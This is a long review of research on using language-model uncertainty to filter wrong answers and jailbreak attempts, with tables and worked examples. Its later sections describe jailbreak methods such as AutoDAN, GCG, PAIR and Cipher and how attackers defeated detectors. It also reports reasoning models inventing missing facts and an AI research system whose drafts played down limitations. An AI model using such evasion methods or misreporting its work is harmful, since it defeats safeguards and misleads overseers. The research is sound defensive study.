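| Model | Answers correct | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
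|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Each figure comes from about 150 test questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, which score works better clearly depends on the model.

Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. Phillips and colleagues used discrete semantic entropy, which is 0 if all ten samples agree and about 0.33 if one disagrees. No value in between is possible, so no threshold can separate the right answers at zero from the wrong ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will produce ten matching samples about 60% of the time. More samples would distinguish some of these answers, but would not help when the model gives the same wrong answer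 every time. The probe did assign different risk scores to the answers at zero entropy, and often scored the wrong ones higher.

Confident errors can limit how far abstaining reduces selective risk, the error rate on the questions a model answers. Phillips and colleagues found that for Ministral on BioASQ, no entropy score could bring this rate down to 15% at a useful level of coverage. When they tuned a threshold on held-out questions to meet a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above it. Tied scores cannot fully explain this, because two of the three entropy scores vary continuously. Confident wrong answers were mixed in with confident right ones. Scores that included the probe reached lower error rates and came closer to their targets.

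### Why the AUROC did not show it

Ministral's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, the highest of the four models. Combining it with the probe lowered the AUROC to 0.79 but improved results at strict targets, so anyone using AUROC to choose between the two scores for a cautious service would have picked the wrong one.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them all its samples agree, and 60 of those answers are wrong. The other 400 answers all have the same, higher entropy, and 300 of them are wrong. The AUROC is 0.84, because most wrong answers have higher entropy than most right ones. But the strictest filter that still answers anything has to answer all 600 questions in the first group, with an error rate of 10%. If a service needs an error rate of 5%, no threshold on this score can achieve it. The AUROC counts every pair of a wrong and a right answer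 equally, while a strict filter's error rate depends only on the most confident answers.

### What the probe added

The benefit of combining the signals depended on which entropy score Phillips and colleagues started from. Length-corrected negative log-likelihood and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy both take little compute, and adding the correctness probe to either one raised the average AUROC on all three question sets. Adding it to semantic entropy itself raised the average only from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and lowered it slightly on the other two.

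Phillips and colleagues also measured how far the actual error rate was from its target, averaged over targets between 5% and 30%. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut this gap from 8.4 percentage points to 5.3. On BioASQ, the gap shrank for Gemma and Ministral but grew for Llama and Qwen. The exception they discuss is MedicalQA, where neither the probe alone nor the combination came reliably closer to the targets than semantic entropy alone. The models got only 17% to 23% of those questions right, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when a model is so often wrong.

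So the probe is a partial remedy, and it was weakest on the dataset closest to clinical use. It also needs labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, as is usually the case in deployment. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that models this small may also fail differently from large ones.

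### Confident errors despite the right information

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that do not come from gaps or falsehoods in the training data. They selected questions that a model answered correctly over repeated attempts, then asked them again inside a slightly different prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

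Simhi and colleagues then measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Abstaining more often would have caught more of these errors but also withheld more correct answers.

Neither instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) nor larger size made the models less certain of these errors. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

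The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. For Llama on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors from the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Random noise is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the 10% to 40% range is a share of the errors a model made despite having the right information, and Simhi and colleagues used prompts they expected to cause such errors, so the range does not estimate how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

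In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the question, or changing the instructions or sampling settings, ever turned a model's wrong answer into the right one. They call errors that none of these changes fixed "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word in nearly the opposite sense, so "persistent errors" is clearer. In two models of 8 and 12 billion parameters, 36% of the questions answered wrongly were persistent errors when the instructions asked only for an answer. When some instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, mostly because the model now admitted uncertainty on the rest.

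Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of persistent errors in the larger group and 50% in the small group that remained. Their average scores were highest on questions where the model would express uncertainty if given the option. The seven did not include semantic entropy, and their results varied widely, but the pattern is a problem for any such filter because, if developers train models to express uncertainty, the errors left for the filter will increasingly be confident ones. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used internal activations did best on persistent errors, which is consistent with Phillips and colleagues' findings with their probe.

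### Questions that should not get a direct answer

Some factual harm starts with a false assumption in the user's question. For example, a user may ask why a treatment works when it does not, and any explanation of why it works would be wrong. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models on 1,000 real questions from an online forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two halves apart, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. Classifiers trained on internal activations reached 0.69 to 0.73. Wagner did not test semantic entropy.

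Other questions leave out essential information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The answering model itself has to abstain, by saying that it cannot answer or by asking for the missing detail. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

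Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Their working contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. Longer reasoning improved one model's accuracy on answerable questions, while its abstention stayed level or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training pushes models towards definite ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

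Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in newer reasoning models from six families. These models abstained less reliably than people did, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of distinguishing solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not abstain on the unsolvable ones.

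Training can reduce this weakness. Tsvilodub and colleagues fine-tuned several small models with a reward that penalises reasoning that continues after it is clear whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little effect on answerable questions.

A filter placed after a reasoning model may therefore find more evidence of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answer. Entropy would flag the prednisone answer if the model invented a different weight for the dog in each sample. If it assumed 20 kg every time, every sample would give 100 mg and the entropy would be zero.

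Results on medical exam questions give some reason to worry about this. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed details needed to reach the right answer and measured uncertainty by how many of the multiple-choice options a model could not rule out. Removing the details raised uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain did. For most models, the measure responded more to the format of the question than to the loss of facts needed to answer it.

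### A wrong dose and a wrong date

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of error would not measure how much damage the error does. Suppose one user asks what year a film came out and another asks for a child's dose of a medicine. The model has a 15% chance of being wrong about the film and a 2% chance of being wrong about the dose. Let the loss be 0.2 for withholding either answer, 1 for a wrong year and 100 for a wrong dose. Answering has an expected loss of 0.15 for the film and 2 for the dose, so the service should give the year and withhold the dose.

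No single cutoff on the chance of error can withhold the dose and still give the date, because a cutoff low enough to withhold the dose, below 2%, also withholds the date. The service would need separate limits, such as 20% for film dates and 0.2% for doses. Abstaining based on entropy could not bring Ministral's error rate on BioASQ down even to 15%, which is far above the limit for doses, and ten matching samples are too few to show that an error rate is as low as 0.2%.

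The calculation of semantic entropy does not include the consequences of an error, and the tests do not measure them either. Phillips and colleagues score each answer as 0 or 1, so a wrong dose and a wrong date count the same. Entropy could happen to be higher for dangerous errors in some service, but a developer would have to measure that.

Errors in medical answers vary greatly in severity. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 responses, 449 contained something unsupported, most often a citation that could not be verified, but only 65 contained something that might change a patient's treatment. Across the models, the rate of unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100% and the rate of content that might change treatment ranged from 10% to 16%, and the two rates ranked the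 models differently. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because 45 of the questions mentioned an invented device, protocol or other detail to test whether the model would accept it. Allaf and Ozcan also defined the severity categories themselves, after their main analysis.

Withholding an answer can also cause severe harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice, and had specialists rate how much harm each possible action could do if taken or left out. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed.

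A doctor who gets no answer from a model will usually still do something, so 37% overstates the loss from abstaining. The example used a constant 0.2 for this loss, but it clearly varies from case to case. A service has to set both this loss and the loss from a wrong answer based on what the user is asking about and what might happen next.

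## What a model's uncertainty shows on harmful requests

Instructions for making a weapon can be accurate and still harmful. If a model's uncertainty predicts harm on requests for such instructions, the link must come from something other than error. The most likely explanation is safety training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests and changes how it distributes probability across possible responses to them.

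The claim that language models are safer when they abstain if unsure comes from Tomani and colleagues, who report that abstaining can "increase safety by 70% up to 99%". Their experiment found a real effect, but it is narrower than that phrase suggests.

### The test on adversarial prompts

Tomani and colleagues compared three models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The base model was trained only to continue text. Vicuna had extra training on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations. The third, here called the chat model, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of answers.

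Each model answered two sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, AttaQ and AutoDAN. AttaQ contains adversarial questions. Each AutoDAN prompt combines a malicious request with readable text that an algorithm generated to make a model comply. AutoDAN was reportedly one of the few sets that had worked against Llama 2.

An answer counted as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". The table gives the share of safe answers and the AUROC of four scores for detecting unsafe answers. The last score is the number of hedge words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", in the answer.

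| Prompts | Model | Safe answers | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | Hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Base | 7.4% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| AttaQ | Vicuna | 54.1% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AttaQ | Chat (RLHF) | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| AutoDAN | Base | 9.0% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 11.5% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
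| AutoDAN | Chat (RLHF) | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The three probability-based scores worked well for the chat model, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.99, but were mostly near chance for the other two models. On AutoDAN, the base model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.24, so a filter that withheld the model's most uncertain answers would have removed safe answers at a higher rate than unsafe ones.

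A model that often declines harmful requests does not necessarily have informative uncertainty scores. Vicuna gave safe answers to more than half of the AttaQ prompts, yet none of its uncertainty scores on that set did better than chance.

Hedge words gave almost no information about the chat model's safety under these labels, but they were the best signal in another part of the same paper. When Tomani and colleagues mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as what colour iPhone Einstein preferred, hedge words had an AUROC of 0.75 after RLHF, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.48 for negative log-likelihood. A model can evidently express doubt in words without its probabilities showing it, and vice versa. An operator who wants to abstain when the model is uncertain therefore has to choose a measure of uncertainty for that specific purpose, since one that works well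 for another purpose can be useless here.

### What 70% and 99% measure

Tomani and colleagues report that on AutoDAN, a cutoff on negative log-likelihood could catch 99% of the chat model's unsafe answers while withholding 10% of its safe ones. On AttaQ, it could catch 70% of the unsafe answers while withholding 30% of the safe ones.

The AttaQ result is much weaker than it sounds. Out of 1,000 answers, the cutoff would withhold about 55 of the 79 unsafe ones and 276 of the 921 safe ones, a third of the total. Of the 669 answers that passed, 24 would be unsafe, so selective risk would fall from 7.9% to 3.6%.

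Tomani and colleagues also report what happens when the model withholds only the tenth of its answers with the highest negative log-likelihood. The share of safe answers rises from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN and from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ. These figures look similar because both start above 92%, but the number of unsafe answers caught is very different:

| Per 1,000 answers | AutoDAN | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|
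| Unsafe before withholding | 75 | 79 |
| Answers remaining | 900 | 900 |
| Unsafe among those remaining | about 5 | about 44 |
| Unsafe answers caught | about 70 (93%) | about 35 (44%) |
| Safe answers withheld | about 30 | about 65 |

Withholding a tenth of the answers at random would catch 10% of the unsafe ones, so the score is clearly informative on both sets. But on AttaQ it still misses more than half of the unsafe answers.

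Users also lose little when the filter withholds a safe answer. These answers count as safe because they contain a refusal phrase, so withholding one mostly replaces one refusal with another. The 10% and 30% rates therefore do not estimate how often the filter would inconvenience people with ordinary requests. Nothing else in the safety test does either, because all of its prompts were adversarial.

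That omission matters because most services receive far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 resemble the AutoDAN prompts. About 15 of those 200 would get unsafe answers, and a cutoff that caught 93% of the unsafe answers would stop 14. If the same cutoff also withheld 10% of the answers to the 9,800 harmless requests, it would stop 980 acceptable answers, or 70 for every unsafe answer it stopped.

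The true figure could be much higher than 10%, because Tomani and colleagues did not correct negative log-likelihood for length. Suppose a 40-token refusal averages 0.1 nats per token and a 600-token bedtime story averages 0.5. The refusal would score 4 and the story 300. A cutoff chosen to separate refusals from everything else would withhold the story, along with most other long answers.

### Who decides that an answer is unsafe

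Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to label answers, but Tomani and colleagues checked it against human judgment. Three people judged each AutoDAN answer, and their majority verdict always matched the phrase-based label. Llama Guard, Meta's harm classifier, did worse on the same answers. It labelled all of them safe, including the 7.5% that the human judges considered unsafe.

This check makes the labels more credible, but it also weakens the case for using uncertainty. If a phrase search reproduces the human verdicts exactly, it is a perfect detector on this set, with an AUROC of 1. Negative log-likelihood scores slightly lower, at 0.99, and unlike the phrase search it needs the model's probabilities. To be worth using, uncertainty would have to do something the phrase search cannot, such as separating harmful answers from harmless ones when neither contains a refusal, and the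 AutoDAN test cannot show whether it does.

For AttaQ, Tomani and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels from Llama Guard. The model and prompts stayed the same, but the chat model's AUROCs changed considerably:

| Score | Refusal-phrase labels | Llama Guard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.98 |
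| Hedge words | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy fell to chance, while the hedge-word count rose from chance to excellent. Answer length might explain part of this. A long answer tends to have a higher total negative log-likelihood and more hedge words, but its meaning doesn't necessarily vary more between samples. If Llama Guard mostly flagged long, detailed answers, the two scores that grow with length would do well and semantic entropy would not. Comparing answers of similar length would test this.

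Llama Guard's failure on AutoDAN is a reason to distrust its AttaQ labels, so the second column is not necessarily more accurate. But whether semantic entropy detects unsafe answers in the chat model clearly depends on which labels are used. The result for negative log-likelihood is more robust, since it scores at least 0.78 on every version of the test.

### A study in which semantic entropy missed most harmful prompts

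A later study, *The Consistency Confound*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about semantic entropy. Trehan and Chopra (2026) reprint its abstract in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The study tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The idea was that such a prompt creates a conflict between the model's safety training and its habit of following instructions, so its sampled answers should be inconsistent. For example, some might refuse, while others comply or hedge by treating the request as fiction.

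The tests used Llama and Qwen models and prompts from two public collections, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Simpler measures of consistency did better, and the results changed sharply with the detector's settings. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model refused in nearly the same words each time, so the entropy was low and the detector classified the prompt as safe.

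An AI research system produced almost all of this work. Trehan and Chopra built the system from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. They attempted four research projects with it, and three failed. The fourth led to this paper, one of 48 accepted by Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors (*Conference Recording*, 2025). Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed the paper, and most rated it a borderline accept.

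The way the study developed affects how far its conclusion can be trusted. The system first tried to show that semantic entropy worked, then switched to explaining the failure when the first experiment failed, so it arrived at its explanation after seeing some of the results. Trehan and Chopra also report that people had to step in to catch degenerate outputs and statistical problems, and that the early drafts played down the study's limitations. But the published conclusion is negative, so a tendency to exaggerate success is less worrying than it would be if the study claimed the detector worked.

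The miss rates of 85% to 98% are evidence that this detector worked badly, but they do not establish how badly semantic entropy would do with a better grouping method. The study grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), whereas Farquhar and colleagues tested whether answers imply each other. The miss rate also depends on the detector's threshold, and the abstract does not give the matching false positive rate. One AI reviewer criticised the study's reliance on a single variant and a small number of model families.

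### How predictable refusals can explain both results

A model trained to refuse does so very predictably, which could explain both studies' results even though they seem to disagree about whether uncertainty reveals danger. Tomani and colleagues labelled answers, so a refusal counted as a good case. The AI-produced study instead labelled prompts, so a harmful prompt counted as a bad case that the detector should have flagged, even when the model refused it.

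Suppose a chat model receives 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. It refuses 92 of the harmful prompts in the same way every time and complies with the other 8, giving varied answers. Its answers to the harmless prompts vary a little.

| | Number | Entropy | When answers are labelled | When prompts are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refused | 92 | 0 | Good | Bad |
| Harmful prompt, answered | 8 | 1.0 | Bad | Bad |
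| Harmless prompt, answered | 100 | 0.5 | Not in the test | Good |

The same model, answers and entropy scores give an AUROC of 1 in one test and 0.08 in another. In the first, answers are labelled and only harmful prompts are included, and every unsafe answer has higher entropy than every safe one. In the second, prompts are labelled, and 8 of the 100 harmful prompts have higher entropy than the harmless ones, while the other 92 have lower entropy. A detector with an entropy cutoff of 0.75 would catch every unsafe answer in the first test but miss 92% of the harmful prompts in the second.

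This explanation is inferred from the studies' designs, and nobody appears to have tested it by applying both sets of labels to the same outputs. Several findings by Tomani and colleagues fit it. The base model, which had no training in refusing, gave almost no useful signal. On ordinary questions, the 70-billion-parameter chat model was more confident than its base version and its answers had fewer distinct meanings, so RLHF seems to make answers more uniform.

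The reversed ranking fits this explanation less well. If uncertainty reflects a departure from what a model usually does, a model that usually complies should be more uncertain when it gives a safe answer. The base model complied with 91% of the AutoDAN prompts, and its rare safe answers did have higher semantic entropy. Vicuna's safe answers did too, with an AUROC of 0.33. But the base model also complied with 93% of the AttaQ prompts, and there the AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.53, close to chance. Predictable behaviour may partly explain the reversal, but something about the AutoDAN prompts must also contribute.

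This explanation makes the high miss rate less serious for an output filter, which is right to let refusals pass because they do not break the policy. Missing a refused prompt does matter to an operator who wants to find and ban attackers. Based on the figures in the abstract, roughly 3% to 26% of all the harmful prompts were missed for reasons other than uniform refusals. Some of those may be prompts that the model consistently answered harmfully, which would be the serious failures for an output filter.

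If uncertainty mostly measures distance from a standard refusal, a detector could measure that distance directly. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) does this with a similarity score that is sensitive to negation, so that "I can help" and "I can't help" are not scored as near-identical. Its detector compares a model's responses with expected safe behaviour and flags the anomalies. This is easier to interpret than entropy because an operator can see what each response is being compared with. Like entropy, however, distance from a refusal does not show that a response is harmful. A pancake recipe is also far from a refusal, so the detector needs other evidence that the request should have been refused.

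### Confidence in the first word

Sampling ten answers for every request is slow, so some researchers use only the start of one answer. The first token is a natural choice because it often determines whether the model will refuse ("I cannot") or comply ("Sure"). This signal concerns the answer and is separate from how unusual the prompt looks.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured the probability of the most likely first token and treated a low value as a sign of a jailbreak. They argue that jailbreak prompts confuse a model by putting its goals in conflict or taking it outside the range of its safety training. Their harmless prompts came from ordinary conversation and question sets, so the test was more realistic than one with attacks alone.

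They then added two refinements. One puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's prompt. This makes the model more confident about harmless prompts but has less effect on jailbreak prompts, apparently because the latter draw most of the model's attention. The other is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for each token by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

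Temperature scaling can change which of two answers looks more confident. Suppose the raw scores for three possible tokens are 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. Without scaling, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. A temperature of 2 halves the scores, and the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58. The second answer now looks less confident because its remaining probability is spread over two plausible alternatives.

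The next table gives the AUROCs for two attacks. AutoDAN here evolves a prompt through repeated mutation and selection, and is different from the method of the same name that Tomani and colleagues used. Cipher encodes the harmful request and supplies encoded examples. All the scores use temperature scaling.

| Model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, with instruction | Cipher, no instruction | Cipher, with instruction |
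|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Without the instruction, low confidence was a good warning sign in Llama 2 and a very misleading one in Vicuna. Vicuna 13B had an AUROC of 0.05 on AutoDAN attacks, which means it was almost always more confident when responding to an attack than to a harmless prompt. Treating high confidence as the warning instead would work on those attacks, but it would do worse than chance on two groups of handwritten attacks, where the same model's AUROC was 0.55 and 0.66.

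The reversal may occur because attacks such as AutoDAN search for a prompt that maximizes the probability of a chosen opening, typically "Sure, here is". When the search fully succeeds, the model is nearly certain of its first word. When a model resists, as Llama 2 tends to, its probability may be split between complying and refusing. If this is right, uncertainty indicates an attack that has only partly overcome the safety training, and the most effective attacks would be the hardest to detect from uncertainty.

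The added instruction matters more than the temperature. For Vicuna 7B on AutoDAN, temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.17, while the instruction alone raised it to 0.79. The instruction doesn't need to mention safety. On Llama 2 7B, "Let's think step by step" gave an AUROC of 0.96, the same as an instruction to respond in a way that promotes safety. The method seems to detect how strongly a prompt overrides other text around it, which is common in jailbreak prompts but has little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

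Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. When an attacker with full access to Vicuna 7B and the detector optimised a prompt against both, the AUROC fell to 0.48. Attacks developed on other models and then transferred were much less successful, with AUROCs of about 0.9. Detection increased the running time only from 394 to 396 seconds, so it could be a worthwhile extra check where attackers cannot see the model's internals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's effect varies across models and versions.

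### Training a detector on the first few words

A single confidence score can only separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the harmful ones consistently score higher, or consistently score lower. A classifier trained on many token probabilities can learn more complex patterns. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer, which gave 250 numbers per prompt. They then trained a small classifier on labelled examples to separate attacks from harmless prompts using these numbers.

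On Llama 2, the classifier caught 99.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of the prompts in either harmless set. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 93.7%, with a false alarm rate of about 12%. It caught 99% of the Vicuna attacks made with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, but 79% of those made with PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request until it works.

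These tests avoid the problem of predictable refusals because Candogan and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard. The detector therefore had to separate harmful compliance from ordinary answers, which a phrase search for refusals could not have done. Llama 2's opening probabilities seem to carry information about an attack beyond whether the model refused. The results do not show how the detector would treat a harmful prompt that the model refused, or a harmful request without an attack.

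Further experiments suggest that the classifier mostly learned what particular attacks look like. Candogan and colleagues trained versions for Vicuna on one kind of attack and tested them on others:

| Attack used in testing | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% |

The versions of the detector trained on GCG and AutoDAN each caught nearly all attacks of the type they were trained on and none of the other type, which suggests that jailbreaks do not all produce the same kind of uncertainty. Transfer was better between related attacks. PAIR and PAP both use a language model to reword requests, and a detector trained on PAIR caught 84% of PAP prompts, although the test included only 25 of them.

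The classifier also wrongly flagged unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests. On a set of programming tasks absent from its training data, it flagged 67.6% of the prompts to Vicuna. Adding 200 programming examples to the training data cut this to 8.6%. The classifier raised almost no false alarms for Llama 2 on the same tasks, with or without the extra examples. A service that used this classifier with a model like Vicuna would need to know in advance what kinds of harmless requests to expect.

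The classifier was detecting more than an agreeable opening. Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless prompts with "Sure, here is". It did so 96.5% of the time, yet false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The opening is natural when the prompt directly asks for it but forced when an attack produces it, and this difference shows up in the pattern of less likely tokens. The result is good evidence that the probabilities contain a signal, but that signal is more specific than low confidence.

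Attempts to evade the detectors had mixed results. Candogan and colleagues changed the GCG attack so that it also had to keep Llama 2's opening probabilities close to those of ordinary answers. The changed attack never succeeded within 500 steps, while the original usually needed 20 to 300. The full-access attack by Chen and colleagues defeated their detector on Vicuna. Llama 2 is generally harder to attack, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from the detector or the model.

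A detector that uses the model's internal activations can do better still. When Candogan and colleagues replaced Vicuna's token probabilities with activations from its final layer, false alarms fell from about 12% to 0.25% on one set of harmless requests and to zero on the other, and detection improved on three of the four attacks. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) was inspired by semantic entropy but also uses probes trained on hidden states, applied before the model answers. The model's internal state evidently contains information about attacks that is only partly reflected in its confidence.

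Both of these approaches depend on labelled attacks. The first-token method does too, though less heavily, because Chen and colleagues used training data to choose the temperature. They also developed a version that learns its instruction from labelled prompts, explicitly to make the model uncertain about jailbreaks and confident about everything else. Its AUROC on AutoDAN was above 0.97 for all three models they tested. In this version, uncertainty predicts attacks because the instruction was learned for that purpose, so the approach loses its original advantage of needing no examples of harm.

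Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023, and the signal may differ in newer ones. A model that writes out its reasoning first would begin with a token that has little to do with refusing. Refusals tailored to each request would also be less predictable, which should weaken the contrast that worked for Llama 2. An operator would have to measure the signal and its direction again for each new model.

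### Adding a direct check for harm

A filter can also combine a consistency check with a direct judgement of harm. For example, one part could extract a request's structure, rebuild the request from it, and compare the result with the original. A jailbreak prompt that hides its purpose in a story or a code may lose information in this process, and the mismatch is a warning sign. The other part would check the original prompt for harm.

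In this design, the consistency check tests the request, so it does not depend on the answering model being unsure of its answer or refusing uniformly. The two checks also fail on different prompts. A disguised request might pass the audit but change when rebuilt. A plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions would stay the same when rebuilt, so the filter would have to rely on the audit to catch it.

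## Harmful outputs given with high confidence

A model can be as confident when it gives bomb-making instructions as when it names the capital of France. Language models first learn to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text, whether or not that text would break the rules of the service that later uses the model. Safety training makes refusals more likely for some requests, but if the model complies anyway, the probability of each further token depends mostly on how such text usually continues.

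### Forbidden text is often probable text

Many dangerous facts are well documented. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 313 prompts that major AI companies' policies forbid, with at least 50 in each of six categories, including violence and illegal goods and services. They included only prompts that a person with internet access could find a good answer to within an hour. Information this easy to find probably appears many times in a model's training data, and models tend to be surer of facts that appear often.

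Abuse has no correct answer, but an insult made of common words in a common order can have a low negative log-likelihood per token. Its semantic entropy might be high, because there are many ways to insult someone. There are also many ways to write a birthday greeting, so the entropy would measure how open-ended the request was, and an entropy cutoff would block both.

Persuasive falsehoods are also often a likely continuation of the user's request. A widely repeated conspiracy theory has a standard version, so a model asked to write an article promoting it may produce the same claims in every sample. These claims resemble the consistent factual errors that semantic entropy misses, except that the user asked for the falsehood.

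### When correct answers do more damage

If a policy forbids wrong medical advice, withholding the least certain answers removes the most harmful ones first. In cases of misuse, the more certain answers are usually the more harmful ones. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs instructions that work, and wrong instructions may only waste their time. If p is the chance that an answer is correct and D is the damage a correct answer would do, the expected damage is pD, which rises with p.

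In an invented example, a model gives ten forbidden answers, and its confidence in each matches the chance that the answer is correct: 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Each correct answer does one unit of damage and each wrong answer does none, so the total expected damage is 5.9 units. A filter that withholds the five least certain answers leaves 4.4 units, or about 75% of the expected damage. Withholding five answers at random would leave 50% on average, and withholding the five most certain would leave about 25%.

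The filter also raises the average chance that a released answer is correct from 59% to 88%. For users who can't tell correct instructions from incorrect ones, it removes some of the incorrect ones. An uncertainty score that is better at detecting errors is a worse safety filter, because it removes useless answers more reliably.

The result depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. The next table applies the same filter to the same ten chances.

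| Kind of harm | Damage if correct | Damage if wrong | Expected damage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a crime | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Instructions that also do some harm when they fail | 1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Harm that does not depend on correctness | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Medical advice | 0 | 1 | 15% |

The third row also applies to an operator who just counts policy violations. All ten answers break the rules, so the filter stops five of ten violations, the same number as withholding five answers at random.

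The example's weakest assumption is that every correct answer does equal damage. Suppose the answer with a 10% chance of being correct would do 100 units of damage instead of one. Its expected damage would be 10 units, the total would be 15.8, and the filter would leave only 28% of that total. This could happen if the most dangerous knowledge is secret or rare, so that models also have the least confidence in their answers about it. An uncertainty cutoff would then give some protection against the worst cases, but less as models learned more.

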